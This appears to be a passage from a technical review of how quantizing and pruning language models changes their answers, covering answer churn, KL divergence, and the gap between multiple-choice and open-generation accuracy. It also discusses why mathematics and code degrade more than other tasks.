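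That ratio should not be read as a constant of compression, because it depends on the length of the test. Suppose 12% of items flip and each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The median net change would then be about 2.3 points on a test of 100 items and 0.7 points on a test of 1,000. Many of the tests in the collection are short, which also makes identical scores more likely. The churn figures themselves don't have this problem, and they show that equal scores are poor evidence of equal answers. (How many items a claim of equivalence needs is a separate question.)

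### Churn from other causes

A model's answers can change even when its weights stay the same. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured this in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, using two models built to choose one option from a fixed list. Restarting the server, switching serving software or processing questions in larger groups changed at most 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. Four-bit quantization changed more, between 3.5% and 5.8%. Eight-bit quantization changed 0.9% to 2.1%, and the low end of that range is hard to distinguish from the effect of a restart.

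On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the larger model answered six fewer correctly than the original. It got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, but corrected 430 of the original's errors.

Scoring settings can have a much larger effect. Singh took one uncompressed model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and changed the test software's settings in five ways. Each change produced between 0.84 and 1.59 times as much churn as quantizing the model. In one case, a different rule for extracting the final answer raised the GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% without changing the model's output.

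*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models quantized to between 8 and 2 bits. It measured correctness agreement, the share of items that both the original and the compressed model get right. Vicuna-7B scored 52% on WinoGrande both before and after 6-bit quantization, but the two versions were both right on only 29.4% of items. This implies that about 45% of items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. However, WinoGrande has two options per question, so 52% is barely above chance. Two models guessing independently with that accuracy would both be right on 27% of items, so most of the changes are probably one set of guesses replacing another.

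Rababah and colleagues also say that their highest agreement, 68.2% for Mistral-7B on the ARC science questions, implies a flip rate of 31.8%. But the 31.8% includes items that both versions got wrong. Their own accuracies for this case imply churn of about 15%.

Even the 15% figure may be too high. Mistral-7B's score fell from 80.8% to 71.0% at 8 bits and then stayed almost the same down to 4 bits, while Vicuna-7B's rose from 59.4% to 69.9% at 8 bits. Eight-bit rounding rarely moves a score that far in either direction. The researchers more likely scored the original models with different settings from the quantized ones, in which case quantization did not cause some of the flips.

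### Do flips mean harm?

How much the changed answers matter depends on what the user needs. Someone who asks the hypothetical compressed model above new questions of the same kind will get right answers at almost the same rate as before. A company that had checked the original model's answers to particular questions is worse off, because the compressed model gets 90 of the 700 questions that the original answered correctly, or 13%, wrong.

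Dutta and colleagues argue that churn is also a sign of worse writing. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations in which GPT-4 grades the model's replies out of ten. The original 70-billion-weight Llama-2 model scored 7.43, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The researchers also read the replies and found that the 4-bit model ignored instructions more often, made more mistakes and rambled.

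The link between MT-Bench scores and churn is weak. Two quantized versions of the 13-billion-weight model scored 6.86 and 6.81, above the original's 6.52, despite churn of more than 8% on MMLU. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading, but noise could equally account for some of the losses. The 8-bit GPTQ version of the 70-billion-weight model had churn of only 0.26% on MMLU and still lost 0.21 points on MT-Bench. The 4-bit bitsandbytes version had more than twenty times as much churn but lost only about twice as many points, 0.41. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as "only a warning", and this evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

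A compressed model can change many of its answers without scoring lower. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, compared 8-bit and 6-bit copies of Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The copies chose different answers to 15.8% of the questions, yet the 6-bit copy scored 49.8% and the 8-bit copy 49.5%.

Felicio gives a starker example with two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B. On GSM8K, they had the same KL divergence from the original and nearly the same share of changed tokens. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points while Wanda raised it by 4.8, so neither measure would have shown which copy was badly damaged.

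Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction:

$$\text{net change}=\frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

V is the number of flips, f is the share of them that are gains, and N is the number of items. In the invented example V is 175 and f is 85/175, or 0.486, which gives the drop of half a point. If f is exactly one half, the score stays the same however many answers change.

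### KL divergence close to the original

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL divergence can predict a compressed model's score. They scored 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on coding, mathematics, instruction following and other tasks. Across all versions, the rank correlation between KL divergence and average score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, so versions further from the original usually scored lower. Among the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24.

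KL divergence still tracked the number of flips in these groups, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55, but it did not predict whether the flips were gains or losses. The researchers tried 14 variants of the measurement, including longer passages, perplexity and agreement on the top token, and none ranked the closest versions reliably.

Their cutoff for the closest versions partly builds in the result, because they chose it so that the correlation below it was not statistically significant. They also repeated the analysis with every version that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. This avoids the circular cutoff but leaves very little difference in score for any measure to predict. With 22 Devstral versions in this group, a correlation of −0.23 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.6 to +0.2.

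Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Across seven models, they found that accuracy falls roughly linearly as KL divergence rises, even when the compressed model is close to the original. They use this relationship to decide how many bits each layer needs after running a benchmark only once.

Both findings can be true, because a slight downward trend can show up across many models and still be too small to rank two nearly identical copies. Helcig and colleagues note that even an uncompressed model's score varies by about 1% from run to run when software picks its tokens at random, as it usually does. That is as large as the range of losses allowed in the 99% group. KL divergence is therefore useful for rejecting badly damaged copies, but a slightly lower value is not a good reason to choose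 one nearly intact copy over another.

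## Why can a pruned model choose the right option but fail to write the answer?

In a four-option test, the right answer only has to be more probable than the three wrong ones. Under greedy decoding, a model writes an answer only if the answer's first token is more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, of which Qwen3-8B has 151,935. If pruning moves that token from first place to third, the model writes something else, even though the right answer may still be much more probable than the other options.

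### Why third place matters

The reference answer to the Azores question is "Around 1427". In an example with invented numbers, the original model gives "Around" a probability of 0.45 as the first token, "the" 0.20 and "in" 0.15. After pruning, "Around" has 0.20, "the" has 0.30 and "in" has 0.22. Greedy decoding now begins with "the" and could naturally continue with "15th century".

In multiple-choice scoring, the same change lowers the total log-probability of "Around 1427" by log(0.45/0.20), or 0.8. If the nearest wrong option originally scored 3 units lower and its score doesn't change, the right answer still scores 2.2 higher.

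He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Mistral-7B, as reported in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*. Removing eight attention layers, which pass information between tokens, changed the model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 62.1% to 62.0%, but its score on NQ-Open, where it has to write answers to factual questions from memory, fell from 27.9% to 20.9%. Removing eight MLP layers, which process each token separately, lowered the scores to 59.1% on MMLU and 2.0% on NQ-Open. Von Rad and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results, where scores on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, fell less than scores on mathematics tests with written solutions.

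He and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that the option letters usually fall outside the model's most probable tokens, where pruning shifts probabilities less, so pruning tends to preserve their order. Another is that softmax, the step that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, magnifies the errors that pruning introduces. This second explanation can't account for failures under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, because softmax never changes which token ranks highest.

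Their remaining explanation, that one wrong token leads to others, does apply to greedy decoding. In their measurements, the pruned model's output was closest to the original's at the first step and diverged sharply after that. But Shrestha and colleagues found that layer-pruned models can also fail at mathematics and code while writing normal-looking text, rather than repetitive or garbled text.

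### The same questions in three formats

MMLU and NQ-Open contain different questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the format. Wen and colleagues therefore tested Qwen3-8B on the same questions in three formats, before and after using Wanda to remove half the model's weights. They used 200 questions per language from TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering set. The formats were open generation, multiple-choice scoring, and an intermediate format in which the prompt listed the right answer with three wrong ones and the model had to write its choice.

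The study used nine languages because a single pruning run damages them very unequally, which provides many errors to analyze. Accuracy in open generation fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

The main result concerns questions that the original model could both write and choose correctly. After pruning, the model could still choose the right answer but no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. It lost few questions in both formats. (English accuracy barely fell even though 12% of these answers disappeared, so the pruned model must have gained right answers to other questions. This is churn again.)

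Average scores show the same ordering, but they need an adjustment because the formats start from such different levels. The original model scored 90.0% on multiple choice and about 47% in open generation. Headroom normalization divides each drop by the amount that the model could have lost:

$$\text{normalized drop} = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{pruned score}}{\text{original score} - \text{floor}}$$

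Pruning lowered the multiple-choice score from 90.0% to 86.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost 3.2 of the 65 points it had scored above chance, a normalized drop of 0.05. The normalized drop was 0.10 for the intermediate format and averaged 0.21 for open generation, which has a floor of zero. By this measure, pruning damaged open generation about four times as much as multiple choice.

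### How near were the misses?

Wen and colleagues then measured how high the first token of the right answer ranked in the vocabulary. Its median rank was 3.5 for questions where the pruned model could choose the right answer but not write it, compared with 17 for questions that the original model had already failed.

This suggests a near miss, but the rank of a first token depends on wording as well as knowledge. In the Azores example, "Around" carries no information about the date. A pruned model that preferred to write "In 1427" would show the same fall in rank without having lost any knowledge.

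Another way to look for a near miss is to search more widely than greedy decoding does. Beam search keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones. Sampling picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, here from the smallest group of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. For each of 100 questions per language, Wen and colleagues ran a five-path beam search and drew ten samples, and counted a success if any resulting answer was right.

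With greedy decoding, the original model answered 46.9% of these questions correctly and the pruned model 37.8%, a difference of 9.1 points. The difference shrank to 2.9 points with beam search and to 0.7 points with ten samples (57.0% against 56.3%). The pruned model's accuracy rose from 39% with greedy decoding to 74% with ten samples in Swahili, and from 28% to 60% in Russian.

These percentages are upper bounds on usefulness, because someone who already knows the right answer has to pick it out of the ten. The test is also lenient, since a model that writes the right answer once in fifteen tries will produce it in ten samples about half the time. Even so, most of the pruned model's errors remained. Of the 560 questions that greedy decoding got wrong, beam search recovered 20.2% and sampling 30.2%.

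It is hard to pick the right answer without knowing it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied similar errors in 16 uncompressed models that had to answer from memory. They supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token, and about two-thirds of those where the model had originally ranked that token second to fifth. Part of that gain comes from the hint the token gives, since anyone told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" may guess Paris.

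To separate the effect of the hint from what the model had stored, Sok and colleagues also supplied wrong first tokens that fitted the same type of answer and had been about equally probable. Four models continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, where 50% would be chance. So the models held some information about answers they had failed to write. But when one of them had to search for a good opening by itself, it gained only about as much as from beam search, because it was usually still more confident in its own wrong start.

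The most practical repair Wen and colleagues tried was to put one solved example in the prompt. Each gap in this table is the original model's accuracy in open generation minus the pruned model's.

| Language | Still chosen but no longer written (%) | Gap with no example (points) | Gap with one example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 35 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 34 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Swahili | 39 | 23.5 | 5.5 |
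| Bengali | 50 | 10.0 | 7.5 |

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the example may work partly by showing the model what form of answer to give. Whether or not it does, a benchmark that includes solved examples in its prompts can hide damage that a user would see when asking a question without them.

Bengali doesn't fit the idea of a near miss. It has the largest share of answers that the model could choose but not write, yet the example helped little. Ten samples recovered only 12% of greedy failures in both Bengali and Telugu, compared with 59% in Swahili. Tokenization may be part of the reason. Sok and colleagues found that in non-Latin scripts the first token is often a single character, which narrows down the answer much less than an English word does. A high rank for such a token is therefore weak evidence that the model is close to producing the whole answer.

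### Was the multiple-choice test too easy?

The wrong options were right answers to other questions in the same language. For a question about a date, they could include a person's name or a place, which a badly damaged model could still rule out. Wen and colleagues repeated the test, using as wrong options the three answers spelled most like the right one. The original model scored 85.0% and the pruned model 82.1%, almost the same drop as with the ordinary options. The pruned model chose the right option but failed to write the answer for 26.5% of questions, compared with 27.2% with the ordinary options.

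This control does not account for the passage in the prompt, which was included in every format and contained the information needed to answer the question. A wrong option borrowed from another question will usually not appear in that passage, however similar its spelling to the correct answer, so a model can do well by favouring the option it has just read. A harder test would use other dates from the same passage as the wrong options. Until someone runs that test, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the multiple-choice format itself and how much from easy options.

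A second control tested whether a list of options helps by showing what an answer should look like. When the model had to write the answer, its accuracy was 46.9% with no list, 42.2% with a list of only the three wrong answers, and 32.1% with a list of four unrelated answers. Accuracy rose to 75.8% when the list included the right answer, so the list helps by supplying the answer. However, 46.9% is the original model's score, so these results seem to be for the model before pruning.

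The gap also appeared with other models and questions. Pruned Mistral-7B-Instruct could choose but not write 38.7% of answers, and pruned Phi-3-mini 49.6%, compared with 28.1% for pruned Qwen3-8B. On XQuAD, another multilingual set, the figure for Qwen3-8B was 31.9%.

Wen and colleagues also pruned the model with calibration text from all nine languages instead of English alone. Scores improved in both formats, and the difference between their averages stayed almost the same, at 43.8 and 43.6 points. They conclude that better calibration doesn't close the gap. But the original model already scored about 43 points higher on multiple choice than in open generation, so this comparison mostly measures a difference that existed before pruning. Comparing the normalized drops would be a better test.

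### Vague answers and strict grading

The grading rule may exaggerate the failures in open generation. Software converted the text to lower case, removed punctuation and checked for a match with the reference answer. A true but less precise date, such as "the 15th century", fails that check. A correct English answer to a Swahili question would usually fail too. Wen and colleagues report that results under two other scoring rules, one of which gives credit for partly matching words, show the same trend, but neither rule would count these answers as correct.

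Other researchers have built tests that distinguish vague answers from false ones. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) adds two or three broader correct answers to each question in an existing set. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give vague answers their own grade and leave them out of the accuracy figure. In their tests of uncompressed models, fewer than 5% of responses were imprecise or impossible to grade. If pruning makes answers vaguer, as it did in the Azores example, the share could be higher in pruned models. Grading Wen and colleagues' outputs this way would show how many of the failures are false answers.

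### Demoted or erased?

Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning usually lowers an answer's ranking instead of erasing it. Their evidence supports this for answers that appear in the prompt. It provides much less support for facts stored in the weights, because the tests didn't require the model to recall any.

Pruning affects a model's ability to recall facts differently from its ability to use text in the prompt, as the trivia tests in LLM-KICK also showed. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned OPT and LLaMA models with SparseGPT and measured how sparse the models could become before losing more than 5% of their original score. When the models had to answer from memory, the limit was 30% sparsity on one question set and 40% on another. With supporting text in the prompt, the limits rose to 50% and 60%. At the 50% sparsity that Wen and colleagues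 used, pruning would therefore probably have harmed the recall of facts more than the answers they tested.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, argue that compression does remove facts. They stored the activations of four models in four bits and asked 2,000 questions that the models had to answer from memory. Each model lost between 139 and 164 right answers and gained only 44 to 58. The researchers reason that these two numbers would be closer if quantization only made answers noisier. On multiple-choice tests, gains often nearly match losses.

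That reasoning doesn't hold for written answers, because a random change can easily spoil a right answer but will rarely turn a wrong one into the one correct name or date among thousands of possibilities. Losses would outnumber gains even if every lost answer were still the model's second choice. The study also didn't test whether the models could still choose the answers they had stopped writing. It does show that quantized models lose obscure facts first, whether those facts are erased or just can't be retrieved. These models lost 43–51% of the right answers that none of the other three models had got, but mostly only 6–9% of those that all three had got.

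The opposite view, that compression displaces knowledge without destroying it, also has only weak support. Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, arguing that a suitable prompt should bring the knowledge back. They trained prompts made of learned numbers instead of words, without changing the compressed model's weights. The average score of a 3-bit LLaMA-7B over nine tasks rose from 57.55% to 58.79%, and pruned models gained less. These gains are too small to settle whether the knowledge survives compression.

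Failure to recover an answer doesn't prove that it is gone. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which an uncompressed model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but didn't write it once in 1,000 attempts. The low recovery rates in Bengali and Telugu could therefore mean that the information was erased or that sampling can't reach it. Pruning seems to widen an existing gap between storage and recall, which Calderon and colleagues found to be large even in the strongest models they tested. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of facts in their original context, but without extra reasoning they couldn't reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them.

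In small models, pruning also damages the ability to choose the right option. Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. After normalization, the smaller models' multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as their open-generation performance, and only the 8- and 14-billion versions clearly lost more in open generation. Large models may store information in more than one place, so a weakened copy survives pruning, but the experiment doesn't test this. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Phi-3-mini also showed a large gap between the two tasks, though it is smaller than those two Qwen models.

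Wider searching also recovers less of the lost accuracy when the output is long. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to prune Qwen2.5-7B to 50% and tested it on the Python problems of HumanEval. With unstructured pruning, the share of problems that the model solved in a single sample fell from 70% to 49%. The share that it solved at least once in 100 samples fell from 86% to 76%, so about half of the loss remained. After 2:4 pruning, the model solved 17% in a single sample and 38% with 100, which is 48 points below the original model's score with 100 samples. A short factual answer may need just one token to move back into first place, whereas a program needs dozens of correct tokens in a row.

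## Why do mathematics and code suffer more than multiple-choice tests?

A worked solution or a program is a chain of steps, and one wrong step can ruin the result. A compressed model may fail because it has become slightly less reliable at every step, and the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. Or it may fail because compression has badly damaged a skill that most solutions need, such as adding numbers or matching brackets. Testing each step separately helps to distinguish these explanations, because a model that is only slightly less reliable should still get nearly every step right.

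### The gap after allowing for guessing

UNICOMP (von Rad et al.) groups its tests by the ability they measure. After Wanda removed half its weights, Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests, 73% on instruction following and 40% on reasoning. With 4-bit AWQ, it kept 100% on knowledge and instruction following and 87% on reasoning.

To allow for guessing, the table gives the percentage of the original model's above-chance score that each version kept, calculated from von Rad and colleagues' results. MATH-500 contains competition problems, which usually need longer solutions than GSM8K problems do.

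| Version | Llama: MMLU | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: MATH-500 | Qwen: MMLU | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 100 | 95 | 73 | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 100 | 93 | 66 | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| SparseGPT, 50% unstructured | 64 | 48 | 28 | 89 | 86 | 57 |
| Wanda, 50% unstructured | 43 | 25 | 25 | 90 | 87 | 56 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 63 | 45 | 12 |

Pruning Llama to 50% sparsity with Wanda cut its GSM8K score to a quarter of the original, but also cut the above-chance part of its MMLU score to 43% of the original. In Qwen2.5-7B at the same sparsity, GSM8K kept about as much of its score as MMLU, and only MATH-500 lost much more. Mathematics usually suffers more, but the gap depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems.

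The 4-bit Llama models scored 22.0% and 19.8% on MATH-500, compared with 30.2% for the original, although their MMLU scores hardly changed. On 500 problems, drops of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that they may occur because small rounding errors accumulate over long solutions. The 4-bit Qwen models, by contrast, lost almost nothing on any of the three tests.

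### Accumulating errors

If a solution has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,n}$$

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 50-step solution correctly 61% of the time. At 97% per step, it does so only 22% of the time. A test of a single step would show a drop of just two percentage points. Accumulated errors can therefore explain how a model seems intact on multiple-choice questions but fails at mathematics. They are also consistent with the larger losses on MATH-500, although the problems there have harder steps as well as more of them.

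Real steps are neither independent nor equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors concentrate on a few key tokens and that models often correct their own mistakes. They propose two error rates instead of one:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{\,n-k}$$

Here k is the number of key tokens among the n tokens. The paper combines earlier findings without new experiments. Nobody has yet measured k and the two rates on the same benchmark.

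The formula shows why we can't infer the cause of a failure from a final score. Suppose 45 of 50 steps are 99.9% reliable and the other five are 91% reliable. The solution succeeds 60% of the time. If compression lowers those five steps to 75% and leaves the rest alone, success falls to 23%. Both totals are almost the same as in the earlier example, but here the model has become much less reliable at a few important steps.

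### Retraining after removing layers

Shrestha and colleagues removed 25% of the layers from chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, then trained each pruned model on the original model's answers to about 90,000 general prompts. This recovered more performance than training on the answers supplied with the prompts. The table gives retention, in per cent, for models that lost the layers whose output most resembled their input. MBPP+ is another set of Python problems, and XSUM asks for a short summary of a news article.

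| Model | Seven classification tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86 | 26 | 39 | 30 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 76 | 63 | 39 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 | 33 | 28 | 40 | 86 |
| Mistral-7B | 82 | 40 | 51 | 72 | 7 |

Llama kept 90% of its classification score and an average of 63% on the four tests that require writing. Guessing would average about 32% on the classification tests. After correcting for guessing, the share of the classification score kept falls from 90% to about 84% for Llama and from 81% to about 63% for Qwen. Qwen's scores for mathematics and code are still much lower.

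Summarization held up in three of the four models, so having to write an answer isn't enough to cause failure. Summarization is easier because the facts are in the prompt and one poor word doesn't ruin a summary. The result also depends on which layers are removed. When layers were cut from the end of the stack instead, Llama kept only 3% of its XSUM score after the same training.

Training on about ten times as many self-written answers raised Qwen's retention from 33% to 54% on GSM8K and from 28% to 41% on HumanEval+. But it lowered retention from 40% to 26% on MBPP+ and from 86% to 72% on XSUM, so the average barely changed.

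Shrestha and colleagues also trained pruned models on GSM8K itself. Each pruned model learned from solutions generated by its original model, eight for every training problem. This training updated all the pruned model's weights, whereas the earlier training had adjusted only a small add-on. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, against 79.3% for the original. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, against 89.4%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, against 46.1%, but more than half of the solutions it learned from were wrong.

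This training was not the most effective for every model, although the paper treats it as a favourable test of recovery. Llama had already reached 60.1% on GSM8K after the general training, and Mistral about 18%. A pruned Llama can therefore recover beyond 51.5%, so evidence of a lasting loss has to come from other results.

### Tests of a single step

In one of the failures that Shrestha and colleagues print, the pruned model is given a problem about 32 chickens that each lay six eggs a day. It sets the problem up correctly, then writes that 32 × 6 is 364 (it is 192) and that 364 × 7 is 2,448 (it is 2,548). The first error carries into the second multiplication, which the model also gets wrong.

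The researchers tested arithmetic without a written solution by giving models prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checking whether the correct digit was the most probable next token. They restricted the output to the ten digits, so a failure means that the model gave another digit a higher probability, not that it phrased the answer differently. Across three model families, pruning lowered average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining the pruned models on the original models' answers raised it to 51.1%.

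For Qwen, they also let the model write its answer freely:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | One digit (%) | Written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 80 |
| 25% of layers removed | 37 | 22 |
| Pruned, then retrained | 74 | 59 |

The first column fell by 59 points, whereas accumulation alone would have left it almost unchanged. Writing also adds to the damage in the pruned model, whose written score is 59% of its one-digit score, compared with 83% in the original. After retraining, the ratio recovers to 80%, so nearly all of the remaining loss already appears in a single token.

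The original Llama gets only about 60% of these sums right, even though it solves 79.3% of GSM8K problems. Models do better when they can write intermediate results, so the test measures mental arithmetic more than the arithmetic in a written solution.

The results for code are similar. After layer removal, models often wrote code with mismatched brackets, such as `arr[n - 1 - i)`, and one such error stops a program from running. The researchers built 200 Python expressions that each lacked one final bracket and asked Qwen to supply it. Accuracy fell from 85% to 40% and recovered only to 49.5%. Guessing among the three kinds of closing bracket would score about 33%.

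Most of the additional failures on GSM8K, however, come from faulty reasoning. Shrestha and colleagues had a language model classify 100 wrong answers from the original Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained one. It attributed 67 of the original's errors and 66 of the retrained model's to faulty reasoning alone, and 14 and 23 to arithmetic alone. Shrestha and colleagues emphasize the rise in arithmetic errors, but the original fails on about 11% of GSM8K problems and the retrained model on about 71%, so reasoning errors rose from roughly 7% of all problems to 47%. Errors that involve arithmetic account for only about 30% of the additional failures.

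### Repetition

Repetitive text was an earlier explanation for the larger losses in mathematics and code. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, 2025) removed layers from two reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Removing two or three layers from Qwen3-8B destroyed most of its ability on hard mathematics, and raising its limit on thinking tokens no longer helped. MMLU scores declined only gradually. Further training on 10,000 worked solutions didn't restore the original performance.

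The pruned models often repeated themselves. In one example, a model found the correct prime number, 17, and then repeated the same statement about divisibility until the end of the excerpt. The effect of removing a single layer is less clear. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 collapses, while in another it drops much less. AIME 2024 has only 30 competition problems, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points.

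Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation by removing one layer at a time and measuring how often phrases recurred. In Qwen and Llama, removing certain layers sharply lowered mathematics and code scores while the text remained normal. In Mistral, removing layer 24 greatly increased repetition without a matching drop in scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it started repeating itself. A model can therefore fail without repeating itself, and repetition alone doesn't make it fail. Repetition probably matters more for reasoning models, whose chains of thought run to thousands of tokens and give a loop more chances to start.

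### Fewer layers or narrower ones

*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) reports a case with far more retraining. NVIDIA removed 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and trained the rest on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original's predictions. In the resulting Minitron model, the MMLU score fell from 65.3% to 58.7% and the summarization score from 30.0 to 27.2. The GSM8K score fell much further, from 48.6% to 16.8%.

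After Shrestha and colleagues trained the released model further on self-generated answers, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, which they report as 49% retention, but it still failed at one-digit arithmetic. They present Minitron only as suggestive evidence because it lost twice the share of layers and had different training data.

The 49% retention figure also depends on which uncompressed model is used as the baseline. It implies a baseline score of 48.6%, which is what Llama scores before any training to follow instructions. The chat version used in the paper's other experiments scores 79.3%, which would make retention 30%.

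Sreenivas and colleagues gave their half-depth model extra training in mathematics, code and instruction following. It reached 71.1% on GSM8K, compared with 83.8% for Llama's chat version. Code recovered less, with 42.7% on HumanEval compared with 72.6%. A model with 16 layers can evidently do school mathematics, but this doesn't show that the skill survived pruning, because so much training could have taught it again.

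NVIDIA also made a model of the same size with all 32 layers, each made narrower. After the same 94 billion tokens of training, it scored 41.2% on GSM8K, more than twice the half-depth model's score, but only 1.8 points higher on MMLU. So the number of layers seems to matter especially for mathematics.

In *From LLMs to LRMs*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of pruning on an instruction-following model and a reasoning model, both based on Llama-3.1-8B. They retrained each model on its own original training data. The table gives the average decline in score, in per cent.

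| Pruning | Classification | Generation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers removed, 20% | 10 | 23 | 44 |
| Layers narrowed, 20% | 13 | 22 | 50 |
| Layers removed, 40% | 25 | 56 | 85 |
| Layers narrowed, 40% | 31 | 42 | 78 |

At 40% compression, removing layers harmed classification less than narrowing them did, but harmed everything else more. The jump between the last two columns is harder to interpret, because the classification and generation scores come from the instruction-following model and the reasoning scores come from the reasoning model. The original reasoning model also scored near the floor on two of the five reasoning tests, with 20% on AIME and 10% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. On MATH-500 alone, removing 20% of the layers reduced the score by 26% to 32% of its original value.

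Code did surprisingly well in one case. With the best method for choosing layers, the instruction-following model's HumanEval score fell from 84.2% to 80.6% at 20% compression. That score counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works, so it can stay high even when the model has become much less reliable.

von Rad and colleagues argue that the location of the pruning makes little difference. They removed under 10% of Llama's weights, each time from just one region, such as the first half of the layers. Knowledge scores stayed above 92% of the original, and reasoning fell to between 10% and 21%. But the same model kept 40% of its reasoning score after Wanda had removed five times as many weights. A fault in these runs seems more likely than such extreme sensitivity, so they are weak evidence about where reasoning takes place.

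### Quantized reasoning models

Small reasoning models lose much more accuracy from pruning than from quantization. On GSM8K, von Rad and colleagues found that pruning with Wanda to 50% sparsity lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 69% to 12%, while 4-bit AWQ quantization lowered it only to 68%. The 14-billion-weight version scored 89% before compression, 79% after pruning and 87% after quantization.

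Rounding weights to three bits can make a reasoning model much less accurate and its reasoning much longer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested a quantized reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on MATH-500. Four-bit AWQ and GPTQ largely preserved its accuracy. Three-bit AWQ lowered its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average chain of reasoning from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

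The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by cause. The original model made 72 errors, and in 19 of them it had reached the right answer at some point and then abandoned it. The 3-bit AWQ version made 265 errors, including 139 (52%) of this kind. A model that keeps trying new approaches will sometimes reach the right answer by luck, so the model had not actually solved all 139 problems.

Lotfi and colleagues compared the two models' predictions token by token and found the largest differences at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and the smallest at mathematical symbols. They then lowered the probability of 50 words that express hesitation, which removed up to 58% of the abandoned answers and raised accuracy by up to 14.2 points without training. This change would not fix an accumulation of wrong calculations.

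But the 52% comes from the worst case. With three-bit GPTQ, the model made about 142 errors and had abandoned a right answer in 39 of them (27%), almost the same share as in the original model. The small differences at mathematical symbols also don't prove that arithmetic is intact, because most symbols in a solution are easy to predict and the average could hide larger differences at a few hard ones.

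### Lost or only demoted?

Shrestha and colleagues' one-digit and bracket tests point to real damage to skills, whereas Wen and colleagues found that pruning mostly pushes right answers slightly down the ranking. Wen and colleagues pruned individual weights and supplied the answer in the prompt, while Shrestha and colleagues removed whole layers and had their models compute the answer. Neither group tested the other's combination of method and task.

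Demotion could still explain some of the arithmetic failures, because the correct digit may have dropped only to second place. Shrestha and colleagues report the digit's probability and how often it ranked first, but not its rank in the other cases. If correct answers were only slightly demoted, repeated sampling should recover many of them. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, but Qwen3-8B with two or more layers removed still solved far fewer problems than the original model.

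Some of the loss from pruning individual weights comes from deleting the wrong ones. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) adds the model's own written reasoning to the calibration set for methods such as SparseGPT. This substantially reduces the losses in mathematics and code without retraining.

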